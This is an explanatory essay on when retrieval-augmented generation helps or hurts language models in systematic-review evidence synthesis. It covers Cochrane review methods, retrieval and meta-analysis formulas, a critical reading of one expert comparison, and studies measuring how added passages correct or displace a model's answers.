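# Retrieval-augmented generation and unaided language models for structured evidence synthesis: when retrieval helps and when it does not

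## Evidence synthesis and the two ways a model can answer

Evidence synthesis means answering a research question by finding the relevant studies, choosing which to include and combining their findings. Its usual form in medicine is the systematic review, which can take a team months or years. Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can draft an answer to the same question almost immediately, in two ways. An unaided model answers from its training alone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches material from a collection of documents and adds it to the prompt, the text the model receives, before the model answers.

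Whether retrieval is worth the added effort depends on what the question requires. Systematic reviews are a good way to study this because reviewers document every step.

### How a systematic review proceeds

Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) describe a systematic review as an attempt to gather all the evidence that meets criteria fixed in advance, in order to answer a specific question. Their text, *Starting a review*, is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces health care reviews. Reviewers begin with a question and a protocol, a plan they write before examining the studies. A reviewer who already knows which trials had favorable results could unintentionally write criteria that include those trials. Publishing the protocol lets anyone compare the plan with the finished review.

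Reviewers usually organise the criteria for including studies under the acronym PICOS: Population, Intervention, Comparator, Outcome and Study design. A review of exercise for dementia might include randomised trials (design) that compared supervised aerobic training (intervention) with usual care (comparator) in people diagnosed with dementia (population) and measured memory (outcome). Reviewers need to define each field precisely. A "control group" may receive a placebo, no treatment, standard care or a rival treatment, and McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, expect reviewers to decide beforehand which of these they accept. They also note that reviewers studying children under 16 may find a study of people aged 12 to 18 and need a rule for it, such as including a study if most of its participants are under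 16.

Cochrane reviewers may exclude a trial that never measured an outcome such as memory, but not one that measured it and reported the result in an unusable form. Investigators sometimes report selectively, so the missing result can bias the review.

Next the team searches databases of published research such as MEDLINE and Embase. Under Cochrane's *Searching for studies (C24-C38)*, reviewers typically write one list of synonyms for the condition, one for the intervention and one for the study design, join the terms within each list with OR, and join the lists with AND. They aim to miss as few relevant studies as possible, so they accept a fair amount of irrelevant material. They also record the sources, dates and terms in enough detail for someone else to repeat every search.

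During screening, reviewers discard clearly irrelevant studies based on their titles and abstracts, then read the rest in full. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible, and a reason for excluding any study that a reader might have expected to find.

The team extracts the design, participants, treatment details and results from each included study. Cochrane again requires two people to extract the outcome data independently. One trial may appear in several journal articles, a conference abstract and a register entry, sometimes with no shared authors, so the team has to match these reports to avoid counting the same patients twice. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, suggest matching them by registration number, location, dose and number of participants.

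If the studies are alike enough, reviewers then combine their results statistically, in a meta-analysis. Most methods, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain, are variations on a weighted average. If study *i* estimated an effect $Y_i$ with standard error $SE_i$ (a measure of how imprecise the estimate is), the simplest version of the combined effect is

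$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\sum_i Y_i \,(1/SE_i^2)}{\sum_i (1/SE_i^2)}$$

so that precise studies count for more. Suppose a small trial finds an improvement of 0.40 on some memory scale with a standard error of 0.20, and a larger trial finds 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. Their weights are 25 and 100, and the combined effect is 0.16, well below the plain average of 0.25. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that the data are compatible with, runs from about −0.02 to 0.34, so the two trials together do not rule out that exercise did nothing. The calculation treats both trials as estimates of one and the same effect. When results differ by more than chance would produce, which reviewers call heterogeneity, they can use a random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary between studies, or decide not to combine the numbers at all.

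*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items for review teams to report, including the full search strategy for every database, the number of people who screened each record, the number of records at each stage from first search to final inclusion, and the studies that nearly qualified, with the reasons for excluding them. PRISMA covers only reporting, so a team can describe a poor search in full detail. But a reader of such a report can trace a wrong conclusion back to a missed database, a misapplied rule or a number copied wrongly.

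Researchers can use the same records to evaluate AI systems. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *MetaSyn* from 422 published meta-analyses, with their eligibility rules and lists of included studies, and a shared collection of 140,585 articles that mixes the included articles with plausible wrong ones. They score separately whether a system finds the right articles, selects them, and writes a conclusion that agrees with the reviewers'. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the published reviews are an imperfect reference, but they are a much firmer one than most fields can offer.

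### Answering from training alone

An unaided model receives only the question. It breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The parameters, the numbers that govern this computation, do not change after training. Anything the model can state about exercise and dementia therefore comes from what training stored in those numbers, which is called its parametric knowledge. Researchers call answering this way closed-book, as in an examination without notes.

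An unaided model carries out none of the stages of a review. It may name trials correctly, but it has not searched a collection or applied a rule to a list of candidates, and a reader can check only the finished text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, list the resulting weaknesses: the model's knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, it sometimes invents answers, and it cannot point to the passage that supports a correct one. In its favour, it has no search step that can go wrong.

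### Answering from fetched passages

A RAG system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. Software splits each document into passages, usually of a few hundred words at most. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. An embedding model, a smaller network trained for the purpose, then converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors in an index.

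When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector *q* as well, and the software compares *q* with the vector *d* of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lewis and colleagues ranked by the numerator alone, which gives the same order as the cosine when all the passage vectors have equal length.

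The software passes only the *k* highest-scoring passages, the top-k, to the model. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, regard this step as the main decision in the whole system. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which *k* is 5. The software joins the five passages in document order and places them in a prompt between the instruction "Based on the following context, answer the question" and the question itself. The model then generates its answer token by token, as an unaided model does, except that the passages are now part of the text it continues. It still has its parametric knowledge, so the answer can mix retrieved facts with facts learned in training.

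The original system differed in one respect that matters for synthesis. In one of its two versions the generator read the question *x* with a single fetched passage *z* at a time, and the system added up the probabilities of a candidate answer *y*, weighting each by how well the passage matched the question:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Processing each retrieved passage separately suits a question whose answer is in a single passage. The generator cannot compare trials this way, but it can when all *k* passages are in the same prompt.

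Two quantities describe how well the search did. Let *G* be the set of right articles, for instance those that the human reviewers included, and let $P_k$ be the set that the system fetched. Then

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{|P_k \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision at } k = \frac{|P_k \cap G|}{|P_k|}$$

Recall, which reviewers call sensitivity, is the share of eligible articles that the system fetched, and precision is the share of fetched articles that are eligible. If 20 articles are eligible and a system fetches 10, of which 8 are eligible, recall is 0.4 and precision is 0.8. Fetching 100 might bring in 18 of the 20, for a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.18. A small *k* also limits recall, however good the ranking is. The reviews in *MetaSyn* have on average 17.5 included articles in the collection, and for a review of about that size, a system that passes five articles to the model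 cannot exceed a recall of roughly 0.29.

Several variants change this basic path:

- **Metadata filters** restrict the search to passages whose records meet a stated condition, such as a range of publication years. In the system that Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts*, describe, software infers the conditions from the wording of the question and ranks by similarity only what passes them.
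- **GraphRAG** relies on a knowledge graph, a store of entities joined by typed links (drug, inhibits, protein). The system either follows links outward from the entities or passages that match the question, or reads summaries of clusters of related entities that software wrote beforehand.
- **Agents** search repeatedly. The model itself chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, where in a fixed pipeline the designer made those choices.
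- **Oracle retrieval** is a test condition and not a product. Researchers hand the model exactly the right sources, so that errors in the answer no longer come from a failed search.

### One question in four forms

A request about exercise and dementia can require different work depending on how it is worded. The four versions below match the question types that Rahgozar and Mortezaagha distinguished in an expert comparison. The studies they mention are invented for illustration.

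With eligibility rules, the request might be: *Which randomised trials published since 2015 compared supervised aerobic exercise with usual care in people with diagnosed dementia, and measured memory?* A correct answer lists every trial that meets all the conditions and no others, and it lists a trial with three publications only once. Similarity of topic is a poor guide to eligibility, because a trial that compared aerobic exercise with stretching classes will share most of its vocabulary with the eligible trials but does not belong on the list. A good answer would also mention such near misses and explain why they were excluded.

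Suppose a model is asked to combine trial results to estimate how much exercise slows memory loss. It has to identify the trials it uses, put their results on a common scale, and give a combined estimate with its confidence interval. "Exercise appears to help" is not enough, even with five citations. The model also has to report how far the trials disagree and, where the studies allow it, why. For example, the programmes that found no benefit may have lasted only eight weeks. If the trials are too different to combine, the model should say so and describe their results without a combined estimate.

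A user can also ask about a chain of links, as in *Through which biological factors might exercise affect dementia?* Suppose one paper reports that regular exercise raises the level of a certain blood protein, and another, which never mentions exercise, reports that people with more of this protein lose their memory more slowly. Neither paper alone contains the answer. A correct response names the protein, gives the direction, source and type of evidence for each link, and checks that both papers refer to the same protein, since they may use different names for it. If one link comes from an experiment in mice and the other from a correlation in people, the combined claim about exercise and dementia is a hypothesis, and the response should present it as one.

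Finally, someone may want only a broad overview, such as an answer to *What are the main themes in research on exercise and dementia?* No rule determines which studies to include, and no single paper is essential. A correct answer makes no false statements and covers the main areas of research roughly in proportion to the attention each has received. These might be prevention in healthy older people, treatment after diagnosis, and the biology that might connect the two. Two good overviews could divide the field differently and share few citations, so a checker must judge coverage and balance directly rather than compare the overviews with a fixed list.

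## An expert comparison across kinds of question

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha built a retrieval-augmented system to reduce research waste, meaning studies that repeat earlier work or report too little to be useful. They ran it on two collections of papers, one on dementia and sport and the other on non-communicable diseases such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease. Domain experts then compared its answers with those of unaided models. They preferred the answer with retrieval on 25% of the queries and the answer without it on 20%. Their preference seemed to depend on the kind of question.

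### What the system could draw on

The system keeps each collection in three forms. One is a relational database, made of tables that software can filter and count. It holds each paper's authors, journal and year, along with PICOS flags, which mark whether the title and abstract adequately describe each of the five PICOS elements. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha built Kernel, the classifier that assigns the flags, by further training PubMedBERT, a language model for biomedical text, on experts' labels. Kernel agreed with the experts on 95% of 284 inclusion decisions about non-communicable disease papers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was a more moderate 0.70.

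Besides the database, the system has an index of full-text passages and a knowledge graph in Neo4j, a graph database. The graph's nodes include papers, passages, authors, topics, interventions and outcomes.

When the system searches the passage index, it applies its metadata filters and then favours passages that do not repeat one another. A language model cuts each passage down to the relevant parts, and a filter discards whatever still matches the question poorly. When the system uses the graph, it finds matching passages and follows their links one or two steps. The model then receives the passages with the type and direction of each link, so it can receive a passage about aerobic training along with the linked outcomes and papers.

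Neither kind of search is good at counting, because a model that sees twenty passages cannot know how many papers the collection contains. For questions that begin with words like "how many", a language model therefore writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the software runs it on the tables. Early versions often failed because of capitalization in column names. The team fixed this by making the system look up the database's structure before writing a query and accept near matches for names. They report that it then reliably answered questions such as how many abstracts contain a given term, and that anyone could check the answer against the database, but they give no accuracy figure. Counting abstracts also doesn't give the number of trials, since one trial can produce several reports.

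A planning loop connects these tools. The model breaks the question into steps, carries them out, and must call a tool for any step that needs facts. It then checks whether the evidence covers every condition in the question, whether a passage supports each claim, and whether the sources are consistent. If any check fails, it searches again or changes the conditions. For the request about aerobic exercise and usual care, it might filter by year and design, search for the comparison, and search again if no passage mentions usual care. Every sentence that draws on retrieved material carries a citation.

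The baseline used the same general-purpose models without retrieval. Both arms ran at temperature 0, so the models always chose the most probable next token. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha argue that this design isolates the effect of retrieval, but it does so only in part, because the retrieval arm also had a loop for planning and checking, and they describe nothing equivalent for the baseline. An unaided model that could plan and revise might have done better.

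### What the experts preferred

| Outcome | Share of queries | Typical queries |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers satisfactory | 30% | No type given |
| Better with retrieval | 25% | Relationships between entities, using the graph |
| Better without retrieval | 20% | Thematic summaries and narrative overviews |
| Limitations that need more work | 25% | PICOS conditions, graph links and topic context all at once |

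Rahgozar and Mortezaagha also write that 75% of the answers with retrieval met or exceeded the experts' expectations. This equals the sum of the first three rows, so it seems to include the queries on which the experts preferred the unaided model. The figure could still be right, since an answer can be acceptable even if the other one is better. But the same sum would also give the unaided model 75%. If each system is credited only with the queries where both answers were satisfactory or its own was better, the totals are 55% with retrieval and 50% without.

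The difficulty with combined conditions may come partly from the PICOS flags. In the dementia and sport collection, 89% of papers passed on study design and 47% on outcome, but only 28% passed on population, 15% on intervention, 9% on comparator and 4% on all five. Kernel reads only titles and abstracts, so a trial may get no comparator flag if its abstract does not mention its usual-care group. A search that filters on that flag would then drop the trial, even if the full text describes the group clearly. Each added filter could therefore remove more eligible papers, although Rahgozar and Mortezaagha do not make this connection.

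They do describe another weakness, in calculation over the records. The system correctly explained that studies with null or unfavourable findings tend to take longer to publish, but it did less well on follow-up questions about whether the delays exceeded particular thresholds. These questions require it to find the right dates for each study, subtract them, compare the result with the threshold and report which records it used. Its answers were least reliable when it found nothing and returned a negative result without consistent sources.

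"No studies found" can mean that no such study exists, that the collection lacks it, or that the system made a mistake. Under a rule the team calls Negative Grounding, when no record meets the conditions, the system says so and lists the exact collection, dates, study-design filters and fields it searched. A reviewer can then see, for instance, that the search covered only trials published after 2015, and can widen it. The rule does not correct a wrong flag, but it shows the reviewer which filter to suspect. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha report no test of how well it works. They also say that complex qualitative synthesis and questions about papers the team left out of the collection are outside the system's current scope.

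### How the abstract and the results differ

In the abstract posted on 16 January 2026, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha write that retrieval did better on queries that required structured constraints, cross-study integration and graph-based reasoning, while unaided models "remained competitive for high-level summaries". The results section supports only part of this. It links the gains mainly to relationship questions and the failures mainly to questions that combine PICOS constraints with other demands. It reports no separate gain for structured constraints alone, and it mentions cross-study integration only in connection with the graph. "Competitive" also understates the result for summaries, which were the typical queries on which the experts preferred the unaided model.

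The abstract is closer to what Rahgozar and Mortezaagha expected beforehand. They write in the methods section that retrieval should help with accuracy and cross-study integration when a query involves conflicting outcomes or structured constraints. That may well be true, and later sections discuss other evidence. But the researchers do not break the results down by question type, so a reader cannot tell how many constraint queries there were or how often retrieval did better on them.

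### How many queries, and which models

The paper does not state the number of queries or experts. Its appendices contain example questions the system should be able to handle, such as which populations researchers study most often, but not the test set. They omit the system's answers for privacy and data governance reasons.

If the percentages are exact, the smallest number of queries that fits them is 20, which gives 6, 5, 4 and 5. Retrieval would then have won five queries and lost four. A sign test asks how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed, leaving out the ties:

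$$p = 2\sum_{i=5}^{9}\binom{9}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{9} = 2 \times \frac{256}{512} = 1.0$$

A five-to-four split is as close to even as nine coin tosses can come, so this result is no evidence that either arm was better overall. With the same percentages, the team would have needed more than 700 queries for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

An earlier conference abstract by the same group, *Reducing The Effort for Performing Systematic Reviews Using Natural Language Processing* (Rahgozar, Mortezaagha and colleagues, 2024), also used 20 user questions. The group put them to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, with retrieval from 846 papers on connections between the brain and the heart, and compared the answers with those of a general-purpose model by counting shared terms. The average overlap was 30.7%, which measures how similar the answers were, not which were correct.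 It is a plausible guess that the 2026 percentages come from these 20 questions, but no source confirms it.

A bigger problem is that the two arms may have used different models. *An AI-Driven Live Systematic Reviews in the Brain-Heart Interconnectome* (2025), by the same lead authors, had already reported the same split of 30, 25, 20 and 25%, and the same 75%. It compared GPT-3.5 with retrieval against GPT-4, a stronger model, without retrieval. The 2026 paper states that both arms used the same models, but it does not name them or cite the earlier paper. A new experiment with different models would be unlikely to produce exactly the same four percentages, so the 2026 figures may well be the 2025 results described differently.

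If the retrieval system used GPT-3.5 and the unaided model was GPT-4, retrieval would have brought a weaker model level with a stronger one, which is a better result for retrieval than a tie between equal models. The finding about summaries would be harder to interpret, since the experts may have preferred GPT-4's overviews because GPT-4 writes better than GPT-3.5. Retrieval's advantage on relationship questions holds up best, because the team reports it in both papers and retrieval would have achieved it in the 2025 comparison with the weaker model.

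It is also unclear how much of the literature was about dementia or sport. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha used topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they share, and found 14 topics, including trial registration, blinding, sample size, the reporting of harms, orthodontic journals and Chinese medicine. No topic label includes dementia, exercise or sport. Many of the papers therefore seem to be about how researchers run and report trials, and the experts' queries also concerned research waste. The results may not apply to a question like whether exercise slows memory loss.

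### How the experts scored the answers

The experts judged each response on the relevance of the retrieved evidence, on its accuracy and fit with the context, and on whether it was adequate for clinical or research decisions. An unaided model retrieves nothing, so it has no evidence to score for relevance. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha do not explain how the experts handled this or how they combined the criteria into a preference. If a missing score counted against the unaided model, the rules favoured retrieval. The paper does not describe any blinding, and the citations would have shown the experts which responses used retrieval.

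The team planned to sort errors into unsupported claims, missed evidence, contradictory synthesis and overgeneralisation, but they give no counts, so a reader cannot see how each arm went wrong. They conclude that retrieval substantially limited hallucinations (invented statements) without giving a rate for either arm. They also leave out mean reciprocal rank, which they had planned to report and which measures how near the top of the search results the first relevant passage comes. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the difficult 25% failed because the search missed the evidence or because the model used the evidence badly.

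The choice of questions matters at least as much as the scoring. *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening* (Ngo and Rahgozar, 2026), from the same month, reports a far larger gap on 234 abstracts about exercise and dementia. Its system, which combined GPT-5-mini with retrieval and a knowledge graph, reached 95% accuracy, against 34% for GPT-5-mini without documents. The unaided model hallucinated in 10% of cases and the system in none.

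Most of the ten questions ask about particular studies or about the collection itself. One asks for the sample size in "the 36-week study", and another for a comparison of durations "across first three studies". No model could answer these from training alone, even if its training covered dementia thoroughly, because the questions don't identify the studies. An unaided model could attempt only a few of the questions on equal terms, including one a clinician might ask, about the best duration of exercise for improving cognition. Even there, the human assessors marked accuracy against the 234 abstracts, so an unaided answer based on sound trials from outside the collection could lose points.

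## What the model already knows and what added passages do to it

A near tie, like the one in that expert comparison, can hide large gains and losses that roughly cancel out. A retrieved passage can supply a fact that the model lacks. It can also displace one that the model had, so that the model gives a wrong answer or refuses to answer a question it would have answered correctly alone.

### Gains on unknown questions, losses on known ones

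Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured the gains and losses from adding passages separately. The test used 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The main experiment covered four small models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters. Each model first answered without passages. Pandey labelled a question known for that model if the model's answer matched the reference answer exactly, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation, and unknown otherwise. The model then answered again with passages in the prompt.

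Let $p_u$ and $p_k$ be the shares of unknown and known questions, which add up to 1. Let *G* be the percentage of unknown questions that the model gets right once it has passages, and *L* the percentage of known questions that it now gets wrong. The net change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = p_u\,G - p_k\,L$$

The 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval. When given passages from an embedding search, it corrected 8.0% of its wrong answers but lost 51.2% of its correct ones. This added 6.5 percentage points to its score (0.815 × 8.0) and removed 9.5 (0.185 × 51.2), so retrieval lowered its accuracy by about 3 points even though most of its unaided answers were wrong.

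Setting the net change to zero gives the share of known questions at which retrieval breaks even:

$$p_k^{*} = \frac{G}{G+L} = \frac{8.0}{8.0+51.2} \approx 13.5\%$$

If the gain and loss rates stayed the same, retrieval would help a model that answered less than 13.5% of the questions correctly without it and hurt one that answered more. The table shows the same calculation for three of the models, with passages from the search and with oracle passages, which always contained the answer.

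| Model | Passages | Gain on unknown (*G*) | Loss on known (*L*) | Break-even share | Share known | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Search | 4.6 | 64.0 | 6.7% | 9.0% | −1.6 |
| 1.5B | Oracle | 10.0 | 57.0 | 14.9% | 9.0% | +4.0 |
| 3B | Search | 6.2 | 53.6 | 10.4% | 13.6% | −1.9 |
| 3B | Oracle | 12.8 | 45.6 | 21.9% | 13.6% | +4.9 |
| 7B | Search | 8.0 | 51.2 | 13.5% | 18.5% | −3.0 |
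| 7B | Oracle | 14.6 | 41.6 | 26.0% | 18.5% | +4.2 |

Pandey concludes that small models are limited by how they use passages, not by search quality. The oracle rows support part of this. Even when the passages contained the answer, the 7B model answered only 14.6% of the unknown questions correctly and got more than two fifths of the known ones wrong. But the net change with these passages was positive for all three models, so search quality determines whether retrieval helps or hurts. The search in this experiment was weak. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five passages included the answer for only 28% of the Natural Questions items and 21% of the HotpotQA items.

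Most oracle failures were answers that had little to do with the passage. At 7B, these made up 61% of failures, and refusals made up another 24%. In one refusal, the 3B model replied that it could not tell from the context who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage named Andrew Lloyd Webber.

Two features of the scoring affect these numbers. First, exact matching rejects a correct answer inside a longer sentence, such as one that gives the Eiffel Tower's dates as 1887 to 1889 when the reference answer is 1889. Counting such answers as correct raises the 7B model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. This increase is larger than the net loss of 3 points, so the direction of the net effect at 7B is less certain than the large loss on known questions. Second, one correct answer was enough to label a question known. Some of those answers may have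 been lucky, and the model might have gotten them wrong on a second attempt even without passages. This would inflate both *G* and *L*, but not the net change, which is the difference between the two overall scores.

### Larger models

No one seems to have published the same split for the large models of 2026, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a paper on ambiguous questions, reports overall accuracy gains from retrieved context. Smaller models, including Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, gained 15 to 30 points, and frontier models gained 2 to 8. The gain for the small Qwen models is the opposite of Pandey's result at the same size. The two papers used different questions and passages, and better search in *Knowing but Not Showing* is a likely reason for the difference, though neither paper tests this.

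A small net gain in a strong model can result from different combinations of corrected answers and new errors. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly alone and 75% with passages. If the passages caused no new errors, they corrected about 17% of the questions the model had missed. If they caused errors on 10% of the questions it had answered correctly, or 7 points, they corrected 40% of those it had missed, or 12 points. In the second case, a system that added passages only to the questions the model missed alone would reach 82%.

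Losses also matter more when a model answers more questions correctly without retrieval. The 7B model answered so few that it could lose 4.4 percentage points of accuracy on those questions for every point it gained on the rest and still break even. For a model that answers 70% correctly, the limit is 0.43 points. A frontier model therefore needs a much lower loss rate than a small model to benefit from retrieval, and the small positive gains suggest that frontier models have one.

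Besides displacing facts, added passages can damage structured output. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) tested retrieval on models writing cancer records in a fixed format. Retrieval improved one model's output, had no measurable effect on a second's, and caused a third's to collapse. The paper's explanation is that a model that follows instructions poorly may fail to fit the extra text into the required format. Filling in a data extraction table for a review is a similar task, so a team should test the model it plans to use with and without passages.

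### The instruction to answer only from the context

Some of the loss comes from the prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, September 2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on factual questions about well-known subjects. The standard prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to say "Not enough information". The model was correct in 77.6% of 147 runs with passages from an ordinary search, and in 83.7% with no passages. With three passages that were true but irrelevant to the question, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

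The model could answer most of these questions from training, so it was following the instruction rather than lacking the knowledge. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the search failed to find relevant passages. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them.

The instruction to answer only from the supplied context could not be used in the arm without passages, so Fasolino told the model to use its own knowledge there. The six-point gap therefore combines the effect of the passages with the effect of the instruction. It is also small, at 123 correct runs against 114, and the runs covered only 37 different questions. The result with irrelevant passages is much clearer, but it applies to one small model under one strict prompt.

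Permission to ignore the passages may not be enough to recover the accuracy lost by adding them. Pandey tested the 3B model on 200 questions with three prompts. It scored 12.0% when told to answer from the context, 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge, and 9.0% when the passages were simply attached as reference material. Without retrieval it scored 19.5%. At this size the model apparently cannot judge whether a passage is useful, or cannot set it aside once it is in the prompt.

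Stronger models fall back on what they know when the passages are insufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions whose passages did not contain enough information for an answer. The models still answered 35% to 62% of them correctly. Prior knowledge explains much of this, and lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions explain some. In other cases, the model combined partial information from the passage with what it already knew.

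But the same models answered more often when they should have declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of the extra answers were correct, since overall accuracy rose. When the passages were insufficient, though, the models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence.

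Which behaviour is better depends on the request. If a reviewer asks which trials in a collection compared aerobic exercise with usual care and the search finds none, the model should say that the collection has none. Naming a trial recalled from training would be an error even if the trial existed. The strict instruction suits that request, but for a general question about dementia it would suppress correct answers for no benefit.

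### The average effect in medicine

A meta-analysis of many clinical studies found that adding retrieval to a model helps on average. It combined each study's overall effect into a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53), where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. At that ratio, a model that is right 60% of the time would rise to about 67%, with a range of 64% to 70% across the interval. A model that is already right 90% of the time would rise only to about 92%.

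The interval describes only the uncertainty of the average. The range of results that a new study might find is wide, as a 2026 meta-analysis on a narrower problem illustrates. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* combined 15 studies of how often a system ranked the correct diagnosis first. Unaided models did so in 35.4% of cases and augmented systems in 52.5%, an odds ratio of about 2.0. The I² statistic, the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 99.6% across all the systems. "Augmented" here also covers agents and models with further training, and most of the comparison is between different studies, so the 17-point gap does not estimate what retrieval alone adds.

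The effect of retrieval in single experiments ranges from a large gain to a loss. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 from 52.15% to 65.57% on 488 questions. The researchers warn that they also wrote the benchmark and could choose background texts that suited its questions, so this gain is closer to what retrieval can add with ideal sources than to what a user should expect.

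Results on clinical guidelines are weaker. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* tested ten models on questions about preventing a heart infection. The gain in accuracy that the researchers expected from retrieval was not statistically significant, and results varied widely between models. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a comparison on the same topic, possibly from the same experiment, in which retrieval left one commercial model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of two others. It also cites a study of questions about radiology contrast agents in which retrieval eliminated invented answers.

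Among medical studies, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* comes closest to separating questions a model can already answer from those it cannot. Giving guideline excerpts to Llama 3.1 8B and to MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, slightly lowered both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and recall. When the excerpts lacked the needed information, the models sometimes declined to answer and sometimes pointed out the gap and answered from general knowledge.

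The researchers then removed the questions for which the models had reported such a gap. On the remaining questions, retrieval helped Llama with complex ones and hurt it on simple ones, as the formula predicts if a model can already answer most of the simple ones. However, this second analysis favours retrieval because it leaves out cases in which retrieval failed, and a user cannot remove those in advance.

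### What a model is likely to know

How many questions a model can answer unaided depends mostly on how often the relevant facts appeared in its training text. Researchers rarely have access to that text, so they use proxies. Mallen et al. (2023) linked the benefit of retrieval to the popularity of the person or thing in the question. Newer studies test a model's knowledge of each fact directly by asking it the same question several times.

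*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (November 2026) did this with models that included two versions of Google's Gemma 4. The version with 31 billion parameters knew nearly twice as many facts as the one with 12 billion, but it still did not know at least 80% of the long tail, the many facts that few texts mention. Extra reasoning hardly helped. The models used up to twice as much reasoning on facts they did not know as on facts they knew, and at least 98.8% of the reasoning on unknown facts ended in a wrong answer.

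The paper also finds that models from different companies mostly lack the same facts. It measures this with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The index was 0.75 to 0.91 for the sets of unknown facts, and only 0.16 to 0.61 for the sets of known facts. Part of that contrast would appear by chance, since two models that each lacked a random 80% of the facts would have an index of about 0.67 for the unknown sets and 0.11 for the known sets. But the measured overlap of unknown facts is higher than 0.67, so asking a second model is a poor substitute for looking a fact up.

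Rare diseases show the same pattern in medicine. In the rare-disease meta-analysis, the accuracy of unaided models was 5.8 points lower for every 10-point increase in a benchmark's share of ultra-rare diseases. The slope is approximate because the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and the share of ultra-rare diseases explained only about half of the variation between benchmarks.

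Small trials are probably part of the long tail too, because a trial with 40 patients may appear only in its own article and a few citations, while landmark trials appear in guidelines, textbooks and news reports. A model may therefore be able to state the general conclusion of a field but identify very few of the studies behind it. In that case, it would be much more useful for writing a broad overview than for listing eligible trials.

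A model's training data contain no results from trials published after the data end, however famous those trials became. The model may also repeat an estimate that a later trial has overturned. Someone updating a five-year-old review mainly needs the newest studies, which are the least likely to be in the training data.

The facts a search finds easily may be the ones the model can already recall. In Pandey's prompt test, the passages contained the answer to about 70 of the 200 questions. Without any passages, the 3B model answered 37.1% of those questions correctly, against 10.0% of the others. A common fact appears in many texts, so the model is more likely to have learned it and the search is more likely to find it. This limits how much retrieval helps, because the search is weakest on the questions the model is least able to answer alone. Searching a collection built around the topic,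 such as every trial of exercise for dementia, should reduce the problem.

### Deciding when to retrieve

If a system could tell which questions a model knew, it could search only for the others. Designers call such a component a gate. Suppose a gate sends a share *a* of the unknown questions and a share *b* of the known questions to the search. The net change becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{gate}} = p_u\,a\,G - p_k\,b\,L$$

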